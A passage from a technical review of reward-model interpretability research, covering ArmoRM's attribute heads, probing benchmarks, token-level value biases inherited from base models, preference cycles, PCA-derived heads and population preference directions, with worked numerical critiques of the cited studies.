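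This design scored 89.0 on RewardBench, with 97.3 on reasoning and 76.8 on the harder chat section. The original Bradley–Terry training required only one useful direction, so the result suggests that the frozen representations held much other information in linear form. The layered design may also affect how a preference develops in the network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found that the score gap between two responses forms at much more variable depths in ArmoRM than in a Skywork model with a single head.

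### Separate directions, correlated scores

Names for the scores are useful only if the scores measure different things. One researcher tested whether they do, in an analysis that has not been peer reviewed. A forum automatically rejected the analysis under a rule against text written with language models, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

The researcher scored 1,600 responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, on 19 attributes. Of the 171 pairs of attributes, 25 had a rank correlation stronger than 0.7. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, and complexity and verbosity at 0.77. Yet the attributes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, and the angles between them explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations.

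The correlation between two attribute scores depends on the texts as well as the weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the texts' representations, the covariance of the two scores is wᵢᵀ Σ wⱼ, which can be large even when wᵢ · wⱼ is zero.

Suppose representations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and two attributes have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The first score is the sum of the coordinates and the second is their difference, so a text far to the right scores high on both. Each score has a variance of 16 + 1 = 17, and their covariance is 16 − 1 = 15, so they correlate at 15/17, or 0.88.

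A linear probe can recover both attributes perfectly from these representations, since each attribute is a linear function of the coordinates. But a probe can be highly accurate without using the right function. If the coordinates are normally distributed, a probe that uses only the horizontal coordinate can tell whether a text is above or below the median on either attribute 92% of the time. Separating the attributes requires texts that differ in the vertical coordinate, because increasing it by 1 raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1.

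The researcher used probes to predict, from ArmoRM's final 4,096-dimensional hidden state, whether each attribute score was above its median. The probes were right between 74% and 92% of the time. This accuracy is little evidence about the named concepts, because ArmoRM computes each score from the same state by a linear formula, so a good enough probe would recover it exactly. The probes made errors at least partly because the researcher first reduced the state to its 50 largest principal components, which kept about 80% of the variance. An attribute whose vector lies mostly in the other 4,046 directions would be hard to predict from those components.

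The researcher attributes the correlations to the underlying language model, which learned from text where good qualities tend to occur together. This is plausible but untested. The correlations could also come from pooling responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts account for a large share of the variation in released reward models' scores. If some prompts lower all 19 scores at once, the scores will correlate even if they are independent among responses to the same prompt. Correlating the score differences within each pair would remove this effect.

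A final test measured how often each attribute score was higher for the response that people preferred. Only one of the 19 attributes reached 65% on 800 hh-rlhf pairs, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2. The verbosity score was higher for the preferred response in 39% of the hh-rlhf pairs. The researcher counts this as a failure, but it could equally mean that people preferred the less wordy response. On 200 HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the score identified the wordier response 95% of the time.

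The helpfulness score did less well on pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness. It ranked 67% of them correctly, while the scores for four other attributes ranked 71% or 72% correctly. With only 200 pairs, a gap this small could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the scores being correlated.

### Six probes for each model

ArmoRM's developers built attribute scores into the model. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar information in reward models that have only one score. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about dangerous requests, and the other labels come from HelpSteer's human ratings.

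For each attribute, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its hidden representation at the last token. The easy version of the task has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. Each classifier is trained in one pass through about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, in batches of 128, and then labels about 1,000 new ones.

The table gives accuracy on the easy version, in per cent, for four released reward models.

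| Attribute | RM-Gemma-2B | FsfairX-LLaMA-3 | ArmoRM | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 79.6 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture preferences effectively, partly because GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B has an average accuracy of 79.6, compared with 75.2 for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But many of the reported accuracies look like the result of always guessing the more common label. Seven reward models score exactly 82.2 on verbosity, and none scores higher. RM-Gemma-2B and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on a different language model, score within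 0.2 points of each other on all six attributes. RM-Gemma-2B's harmlessness accuracy is 54.5 on the easy version and 45.5 on the hard one. These add up to 100, as they would if the classifier gave every response one label on the easy version and the opposite label on the hard one.

If this reading is right, constant guessing averages about 74.4, and several of the listed models do worse. Harmlessness is the clear exception, with accuracies from 54.5 to 90.9. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already reaches 80.4, so harmful and harmless responses must be fairly easy to separate before any reward training.

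Low accuracy is not good evidence that the information is missing, either. Each classifier gets only about 77 to 115 updates in one pass through the data, at a low learning rate. The verbosity classifier trained on ArmoRM's representation is less accurate than always guessing the same label, yet ArmoRM's verbosity score, which comes from the same representation, identified the wordier response in 95% of the targeted pairs. Ranking two very different responses is easier than labelling one, but insufficient training could also explain part of the difference.

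ArmoRM and FsfairX, in the two middle columns, have nearly identical accuracies, probably because ArmoRM's developers built it on the frozen network of FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry model. This illustrates a more basic limit of probing. The classifiers use only the hidden representation, not the head, so they can't distinguish two reward models that share a network but compute different rewards from it. A head could give no weight to an attribute that the classifiers predict perfectly.

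### Do the probes predict useful rewards?

Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two Llama models, on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, to find out whether probe accuracy matters in practice. They used each reward model to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured how often the policy's responses beat the starting model's. For every attribute, the correlation between win rate and probe accuracy on the hard version was above 0.8.

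The correlation with overall win rate was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. Ten models are too few to tell which of the first two benchmarks correlates better, since an observed correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95. The ten models also differ only in base model and amount of data. More data probably improves both the probes and the policies, so any measurement that rises with data would correlate with the win rate. A stronger test would use reward models trained by different teams on different data, as released models are.

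### Distance from the centroids

Huo and colleagues also propose a way to explain individual scores. For each attribute, they group labelled responses into clusters and compute the centroid of each cluster's representations. They then measure the straight-line distance from a new prompt-response pair to each centroid. They interpret a shorter distance as meaning that the reward relies more on that attribute. In one example, a pair with the prompt "How to make a pipe bomb?" tends to lie close to the harmlessness centroids.

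The reward depends on an attribute to the extent that changing the attribute moves the representation along w, so being near an attribute's centroid does not show that the reward relies on that attribute. Suppose the centroid of harmful responses is (0, 5), the centroid of harmless ones is (0, −5), and the head is w = (1, 0). A response at (0, 5) lies on the harmful centroid, but its harmfulness contributes nothing to its score because the difference between the centroids is perpendicular to w. If the head were (0, 1), moving a response by that difference would change its reward by 10 points, even if the response started hundreds of units from either centroid.

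Shared topic is a simpler explanation for the pipe-bomb example. The harmlessness centroids come from a dataset about dangerous requests, so another dangerous request is likely to lie near them. The centroids for the other five attributes all come from HelpSteer, so distances to them may mostly reflect how much a text resembles HelpSteer.

Some pairs lie far from every centroid. Huo and colleagues suggest that these pairs are difficult for the reward model, or that it relies on preferences outside the six attributes to score them. They therefore suggest that developers trust the rewards for these pairs less. They tested this by training a policy with PPO and discarding every sample more than 140 units from its nearest centroid. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when the researchers discarded the same number of samples at random.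 These win rates come from one random seed, but other thresholds between 100 and 180 also gave higher win rates than ordinary training.

Distance therefore seems to help show which rewards to trust, even if it doesn't identify the attribute behind a reward. In a variation of the same experiment, the researchers merged all the labels of each attribute into a single cluster, and the win rate was 63.0%, almost the same as the 63.5% they report for two clusters. A single centroid can't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, so the benefit must come mainly from staying near familiar kinds of text. But a pair far from the centroids might still be familiar to the reward model, which learned from 400,000 comparisons in a different dataset.

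Testing whether a reward depends on an attribute requires changing the attribute and seeing whether the reward changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this in text, using language models to rewrite responses so that one attribute differs.

### Every token as an answer

Reward models' hidden representations are hard to compare because they have different numbers of dimensions and no shared axes. Their rankings of the same answers are easier to compare. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten high-scoring models from the RewardBench leaderboard to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

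Two models from the same developer scored tokens quite differently. The Gemma-based model's highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code.

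Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear unusually often in harmful or rejected training responses. The theory of Razin and colleagues would predict these low scores as a side effect of training if a hateful response and a neutral word for the group it attacks have similar representations.

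The ten rankings all correlated positively, but to very different degrees. Models with the same base model, developer or size tended to agree more. In a regression that combined these factors with the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the explained variation. In the best-fitting version, its coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the base model.

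The base model may still matter considerably. Positions 2, 3 and 5 on the leaderboard all belonged to 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and positions 10, 11 and 12 to 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Neighbours on the leaderboard therefore usually shared a base model and size, and a regression on ten models can't separate these factors well.

Christian and colleagues also plotted the ten models on a two-dimensional map, with models closer together the more their rankings agreed. Such maps can make models look grouped when they aren't. For example, four models that all differ equally from one another can't be equally far apart on a flat page. If they are placed at the corners of a square, each has two near neighbours and a third model 1.41 times as far away.

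A map can also hide groups, particularly when it keeps only the directions of greatest variance. Suppose one group of responses is centred on (−2, 0) and another on (2, 0), and each varies by 0.5 horizontally and 6 vertically. The first principal component is vertical, so a plot of that component alone shows a single mixed group, although the head w = (1, 0) separates the two almost perfectly. A plot of the first two components of a 4,096-dimensional representation can fail in the same way. The original distances or correlations are safer evidence. Christian and colleagues report these too.

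### When the question changes

Repeating the search with "best" in place of "greatest" gave very similar scores. Using "worst" did not simply reverse the scores, because many tokens scored badly for both "best" and "worst", and a few scored well for both, including "sonder" and evasive answers such as "depends".

The rewards have what Mao and colleagues call a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. A code fragment is a poor answer to either question, while "love" suits only one. If the reward were the sum of a score for the prompt and a score for the response, both questions would give the same ranking of responses. The rankings differ, so these models use the prompt, at least for very short answers.

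Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because common words are more often positive. But the pattern persisted in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst" after the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. Reward models aren't trained to prefer common words, so the researchers suspect the preference comes from the underlying language model.

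Single tokens are unusual responses, so a model's scores for them may not predict its scores for paragraphs. Christian and colleagues partly addressed this by using an optimisation method to search for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens, and found similar patterns.

### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". On the positive versions of the question, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The differences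 were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The underlying language models differ in the same way. Gemma 2 2B gives communion words a relatively high probability as answers, and Llama 3.2 3B does the same for agency words. This holds before and after the developers trained the models to follow instructions.

To find the largest differences without choosing words in advance, the researchers treated the change from one language model to the other as an implicit reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, its score is

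½ (p + q) ln(q / p)

The first factor keeps irrelevant tokens from dominating. A token with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1 scores −0.35. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000 has a far larger ratio but scores less than 0.0001. Among the more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest for the "greatest thing" question, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

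Released reward models differ in both their training data and their base models. To separate the two effects, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the difference in values between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stayed roughly constant after about the first third of training. On subsets of Unified-Feedback, more data reduced the final difference, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it.

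The base model influences the later ranking but doesn't fully determine it. The amount of data needed to overcome that influence seems to depend on the base model. A reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the Llama one after about 100,000 comparisons. These experiments used LoRA, which limits how the network can change, so training all the weights might have given a different result. They also stopped at 106,000 comparisons, while Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million.

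The training method may matter as much as the amount of data. Yang and colleagues' released models, built on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues suggest that the text-generation loss used to train these models may preserve the base model's values, though they did not isolate the effect of that loss.

It remains unclear how a preference in a language model's next-token probabilities carries over into a reward. The probability of "Love" as the next word depends on the hidden state before the answer, while the reward head uses the hidden state after the answer, which a language model would use to predict what follows. The experiments show that these probabilities and rewards are related, but not which features of the representation connect them.

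## Splitting one preference direction into several

A reward model with one scalar head ranks all responses to a prompt in a single order. When the training comparisons come from many people, their combined choices may not fit any single order, and an order that does fit may still suit few of those people. Several research groups have therefore tried to split the preference direction into parts that represent different qualities or people.

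### A majority that no score can reproduce

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three raters and three responses, here called A, B and C.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Each rater has a consistent ranking. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. No rewards can reproduce this, because around any three responses the differences cancel:

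(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

To predict a two-thirds majority, a Bradley–Terry model must give the preferred response a reward that is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. It can't do this for all three pairs in the cycle, because the reward differences around a cycle must sum to 0 and these would sum to 2.08. If the three pairs are equally common in the training data, the model minimizes its loss by giving all three responses the same reward. Its average loss is then 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a predictor that knew the true shares.

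The compromise changes if some pairs are more common than others. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on how often each response was sampled. For example, if A is sampled twice as often as B or C, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer C to B, although two thirds of the raters prefer B. C gets a higher reward than B because C usually wins against A, the most common opponent, while B usually loses to A.

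A larger representation doesn't help a single head reproduce the cycle, because the three difference vectors around the cycle sum to zero, and so do their inner products with any head. Separate heads can reproduce each rater's ranking. For example, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, −1), the head (0, −1) gives rater 1's ranking, (−1, 1) gives rater 2's and (1, 0) gives rater 3's. The average of the three heads is the zero vector, which scores all the responses equally.

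A single reward head can also misrepresent raters whose preferences contain no cycles. If half of the raters always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one, giving both answers equal rewards fits the pooled data perfectly but predicts each rater's choices no better than chance. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent cycles, but it still combines all raters' preferences into one prediction.

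### Merged responses and irreconcilable raters

A cycle only costs a reward model anything if its representation can tell the responses apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, build a theory on this observation. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve by knowing exactly what share of raters prefers each response. For each pair, let p be that share and let s be the share the reward model predicts. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the representation can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss then splits exactly into two terms:

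excess loss = average of D(p, q) + average of D(q, s)

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the distinctions that disappear when the representation merges responses. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score fits the preferences that remain visible.

In the three-rater example, a representation that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but its agreement cost is at least 0.057 per comparison. If the representation merges A and C, the merged group beats B half the time on average, because A wins two thirds of the votes against B and C wins one third. Every visible preference is then an even split, which equal rewards fit perfectly, so the agreement cost falls to zero while the embedding loss rises to 0.057.

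Merging two responses usually discards the raters' agreement as well as their conflict. If 90% of raters prefer one response and the representation merges the two, the embedding loss on that pair is 0.37. A scalar can recover all of that loss once the responses are separated. Dong and colleagues prove that the mean squared error from merging can't rise as a representation becomes richer, if each richer version keeps every distinction the previous one made. A strong cycle in the raters' preferences also remains visible unless that error is large. The guaranteed minimum for the agreement cost can therefore rise while the minimum for the embedding loss falls.

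A richer representation cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss on the pooled preferences if the form of the head is unrestricted, because the head can still compute any score that it could compute from the coarser representation. The paper's bound applies only to rewards whose predictions are no further from an even split than q is, and ordinary training does not impose that restriction.

As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in experiments with synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size. If each larger representation contained the smaller ones and the head were fitted perfectly, the sum couldn't rise with size, so imperfect fitting or some other feature of the experiments must contribute. For the real data, the researchers used general-purpose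 sentence encoders instead of trained reward models.

The split is also awkward to apply to an actual reward model because two different texts almost never have exactly the same 4,096 coordinates. The embedding loss is therefore practically zero by definition, and the agreement cost includes everything else, even preferences that a more flexible head could express but a linear one can't.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the representation and the reward together would find a good balance. They analyse a loop in which each round makes high-reward responses more common before the reward model is trained again. The loop isn't guaranteed to reduce the merging error or the share of cycles, and it stops changing only when all the responses it still produces have equal reward. This result doesn't apply to a single training run on a fixed set of comparisons.

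### Principal components as heads

One way to get different heads for different people or tasks is to fit them to ratings of named attributes, as ArmoRM's developers did, but those ratings are expensive to collect. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts heads from ordinary comparisons. It calls the result a Decomposed Reward Model and builds it in four steps.

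1. Run a frozen network on about 550,000 comparisons and record the difference vector of each one.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the difference vectors.
3. Use each of the first 50 components as a head, and its negative as another, because the analysis doesn't determine which end of a component is better.
4. For a new user, measure the Bradley–Terry loss of all 100 heads on a few of the user's comparisons and average the heads, with more weight on those with a lower loss.

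The weight of head i is

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / (e^(−L₁) + … + e^(−L₁₀₀))

where Lᵢ is its average loss on the user's comparisons. Suppose there are only two components and one comparison. The first component gives the user's choice a margin of 2 and the second gives it a margin of 0. The first component and its negative have losses of 0.13 and 2.13, so their weights are 0.44 and 0.06. The second component and its negative both get 0.25 and cancel out. The user's head is therefore 0.38 times the first component.

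The components depend little on which responses people preferred. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns a difference vector d into −d, and both contribute equally to the variance in every direction. The standard software that the researchers used also subtracts the average difference vector first, which removes the simplest estimate of what people prefer. Suppose half of the difference vectors are (4, 1) and the other half are (−4, 1). The head (0, 1) ranks every pair correctly, but it is the last principal component because there is no variance in that direction once the average is subtracted. The first component is (1, 0), which ranks only half of the pairs correctly.

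Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that preference learning should favour a principal component. They assume that the average difference vector is zero and approximate the error 1 − σ(m), for a small margin m, as 1/2 plus an unspecified constant times m. Their argument only works if the constant is positive, but it is −1/4. With the correct sign, the only solution is a head whose weights are all zero, as one would expect if the differences have no average direction, so the case for the method rests on its results.

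In two networks that Yang and colleagues had already trained as reward models, the first component was the most accurate overall. The Gemma network's first component scored 73.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for a newly trained head. This makes sense if the original reward training had stretched the representations along its own head, since that direction would then account for much of the variance. There is less reason to expect the same result in a language model without reward training.

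The researchers tested the whole method on RewardBench and on RPR, a test set of preferences that depend on a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. They treated each category as a user and set the weights using 15 comparisons from each RewardBench section and 5 from each RPR category. They weighted the random heads in the same way as the components. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

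| Network | Test | One trained head | 100 random heads | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 82.3 | 93.1 |
| gemma-2-9b-it language model | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
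| gemma-2-9b-it language model | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

The principal components score highest in every row, but the trained head is a weak baseline because it gets no examples from the category. With the Gemma reward model on RPR, the components gain 18.6 points over the trained head and random heads gain 13.4, so most of the improvement comes from adapting to the category. The components' lead over random heads is 5.2 points there and larger in most other rows. For the Llama model on RPR, a second set of random heads, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, reached 87.5%. According to the paper's table, the relative gains for gemma-2-9b-it are 9.4% and 6.7% over the trained head, and 7.8% and 26% over random heads. The paper's text incorrectly gives the second pair as the gains over the trained head.

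### Do the components have stable meanings?

Some components are very accurate on one category of pairs. In the Gemma reward model, a single component ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. Chance can't explain this result, because with about 80 pairs in a category, the best of 100 heads ranking pairs at random would typically get only about 64% right.

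A component that predicts humour does not necessarily represent humour. The table shows the highest-scoring component in each category, with components numbered from 0 in order of decreasing variance.

| Category | Gemma reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 9 and 26 | 10 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 12 | 5 |
| Linguistic creativity | 12 | 37 |
| Scientific rigour | 34 | 0 |
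| Humour and entertainment | 9 | 7 and 37 |

The component numbers needn't match, because they only give a component's rank within its own network. But the groupings differ too. In the Gemma model, one component is the best for both humour and user-friendliness, and in the Llama model, humour shares a component with creativity. Principal components must be at right angles to one another, while qualities such as humour and creativity often occur together. If two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into each other.

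Luo and colleagues say they didn't examine the heads individually and that their method doesn't control what each one represents. They also warn that a head could capture a harmful preference. The heads are more convincing as convenient building blocks than as a list of human values.

### Training named heads alongside the scalar

Attribute ratings give each head a name from the start, and developers can use them while the representation is still changing. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar head and several attribute heads on one network at the same time. Their loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on a set of comparisons plus the squared error of the attribute scores on a set of rated responses, and the two sets can contain different texts.

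Joint training on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the average RewardBench score of gemma-2b-it's scalar head from 64.2 to 71.0. Most of the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 66.2 to 81.1. The attribute heads gained more. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average of their scores rose from 66.0 with training on the ratings alone to 79.9 with joint training. This result is attractive because comparisons are much easier to collect than ratings.

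The jointly trained model was also trained on more data than either model it was compared with, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a representation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a better arrangement of the responses but report no direct measurement of it. One of their theorems is that a high scalar reward guarantees a minimum average attribute score, up to a constant. They don't specify the constant's size, and because they assume bounded representations, the theorem would hold for any large enough constant.

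Joint training should also help fix the position of each prompt's cluster of responses, at least along the attribute heads, because ratings, unlike comparisons, leave no free constant for each prompt.

### One direction for a population

RPR's categories stand in for users, but each category has a clear criterion, and real people may not differ so neatly. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether a separate direction could be recovered for each individual in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They used two datasets that record who made each choice, PRISM (1,500 people in 75 countries) and Community Alignment (15,000 people in five countries).

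The researchers took hidden representations from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and kept the network frozen. They gave each user u the head

w_u = v + e_u

where v is a population direction that all users share and e_u is the user's own deviation from it. Both are combinations of a small number of learned directions, usually eight. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all users' comparisons, plus separate penalties on the squared length of v and the average squared length of the deviations. For PRISM, the researchers used 1,029 users with about 15 held-out comparisons each. For Community Alignment, they mostly used a sample of 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons.

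On Community Alignment, the fitted model was 3.0 points more accurate than the pretrained head, which scored 64.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from the population direction, since setting every deviation to zero changed the fitted model's accuracy by less than 0.1 points. In another test, the researchers fixed the shared directions and fitted a deviation for each of 60 new users. Fitting the deviations to five comparisons per user lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and using 50 comparisons gave no improvement.

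The method can find personal directions when they are strong. In a synthetic population of 60 users with deliberately conflicting tastes, one shared direction predicted 52% of choices and each user's own direction predicted 91%. The researchers also planted opposing preferences in two groups of PRISM users, and held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They note that this doesn't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or that a linear direction can't express. The result still suggests that success on well-defined categories such as humour is poor evidence that a few comparisons will capture a real person's taste.

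LoRe, a related method that Avinandan Bose and colleagues published in 2025, had earlier appeared to predict about 98% of held-out choices. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists. The rejected texts therefore reached the network with brackets and quotation marks around them, and a head could identify the chosen response from punctuation alone. When the formatting was corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained head. Bose and colleagues confirmed privately that this problem had affected their published figures.

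### How the population direction differs from the pretrained head

The population direction is almost at right angles to the head Skywork's developers trained. The table gives results from one split of each dataset.

| Measure | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between population direction and pretrained head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
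| Accuracy of pretrained head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy of population direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy of population direction without its component along the head | 62.9% | 66.3% |

As with ArmoRM's attributes, the scores are similar even though the directions are nearly perpendicular. On Community Alignment, the component along the head makes up only 0.3% of the population direction's squared length, but removing it lowered the correlation with the head's scores from 0.75 to 0.08. Such a small component can have this effect only if scores vary roughly 20 times as widely along the head as along the rest of the population direction.

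Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the gain over the pretrained head doesn't come from the head's own direction, because removing that component leaves accuracy unchanged. This fits the PRISM results, where accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but on Community Alignment it fell by 4.2 points, more than half of the gain. The population direction there seems to combine a little of the pretrained head's direction with something new.

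Two controls support the claim that the fitted direction reflects people's choices. In the first, the researchers swapped the labels of each pair with probability one half and refitted the model. The new directions had cosines of 0.004 and −0.011 with the originals, and their accuracy was about 50%. The same swaps would not change the principal components of uncentred difference vectors. In the second, the researchers injected a preference for fluent text, whose direction is nearly perpendicular to the pretrained head. The fitted direction matched the injected one with a cosine of 0.98 on PRISM and over 0.99 on Community Alignment, so the method doesn't simply return the pretrained head.

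The direction is still far from unique. When the researchers divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.37. Yet their scores correlated at 0.92, and each half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own. Many different vectors evidently produce nearly the same ranking of real responses, so a low cosine with the pretrained head is weak evidence of a different preference. Differences in accuracy and scores are more informative.

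By that standard, the two datasets differ. The PRISM and Community Alignment directions have a cosine of 0.03, and their scores correlate at 0.61, well below the 0.92 for two halves of one dataset. On Community Alignment's held-out pairs, the PRISM direction scored 59.8%, above chance but below the pretrained head's 63.6%. The datasets have different participants, prompts and responses, and any of these could explain the difference. A "population direction" is therefore best read as specific to both the participants in one dataset and the prompts and responses they judged.

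### Concept directions that depend on the writer

To find out what the population direction contains, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with the directions of 11 named concepts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, such as confidence or repetition. The concept's direction is the average representation of the responses with more of it minus the average of those with less. Seven concepts had a larger cosine with the population direction than chance would explain, but the largest, for confidence, was only 0.077, which accounts for 0.6% of the population direction's squared length. The concept directions also overlap heavily. Their effective rank is 3.5, and the directions for "safety" and "values" have a cosine of 0.98.

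The researchers then had two language models write contrast texts for six of the concepts from identical prompts.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The two repetition directions, each derived from texts written by a different model, point opposite ways, even though both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. A reward direction could therefore appear to favour or penalise repetition depending on which model wrote the examples. The choice of model also affected whether diversity passed the test against chance.

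Too few examples can't be the explanation, because when the researchers split one model's pairs into two halves, the resulting directions had a cosine of at least 0.85 for every concept. But both halves share the style of the model that wrote them. If one model's repetitive answers are also more casual and the other's are more formal, each model's average difference includes tone as well as repetition. Suppose repetition contributes (1, 0) to both directions, and tone contributes (0, 1.3) to one and (0, −1.3) to the other. The cosine between the two directions is then −0.26, although both have the same repetition component.

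Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers either name the model that wrote the contrast texts or average the directions obtained from several models' texts. Averaging cancels the effects of habits that differ between the models, as it would in the example, but not the effects of habits they all share.

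## Tests that change the representation and measure the score

To learn how the score would change if part of the representation were different, researchers change one part of the computation and let the rest of the network run. Cosines and probes don't show this. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) distinguishes probes, which measure correlations, from interventions, which can identify causes.

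### Contribution and effect

A transformer, the type of network behind these reward models, builds each token's representation by addition. Every layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds a vector to a running total. If the total starts at v₀ and the sublayers add v₁, v₂ and so on, the reward is

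w · h = w · v₀ + w · v₁ + w · v₂ + …

Linear attribution credits each component with its own term in this sum. For a pair of responses, a component's attribution is the difference between its two terms, and the attributions add up to the margin. (Most networks rescale the total just before the head, so in practice the sum is exact only up to that rescaling.)

Activation patching measures how changing one component's output affects the reward. A researcher runs the network on the chosen response, replaces the component's output with the output it produced for the rejected response, and lets the later layers recompute. The patching effect is the resulting fall in reward.

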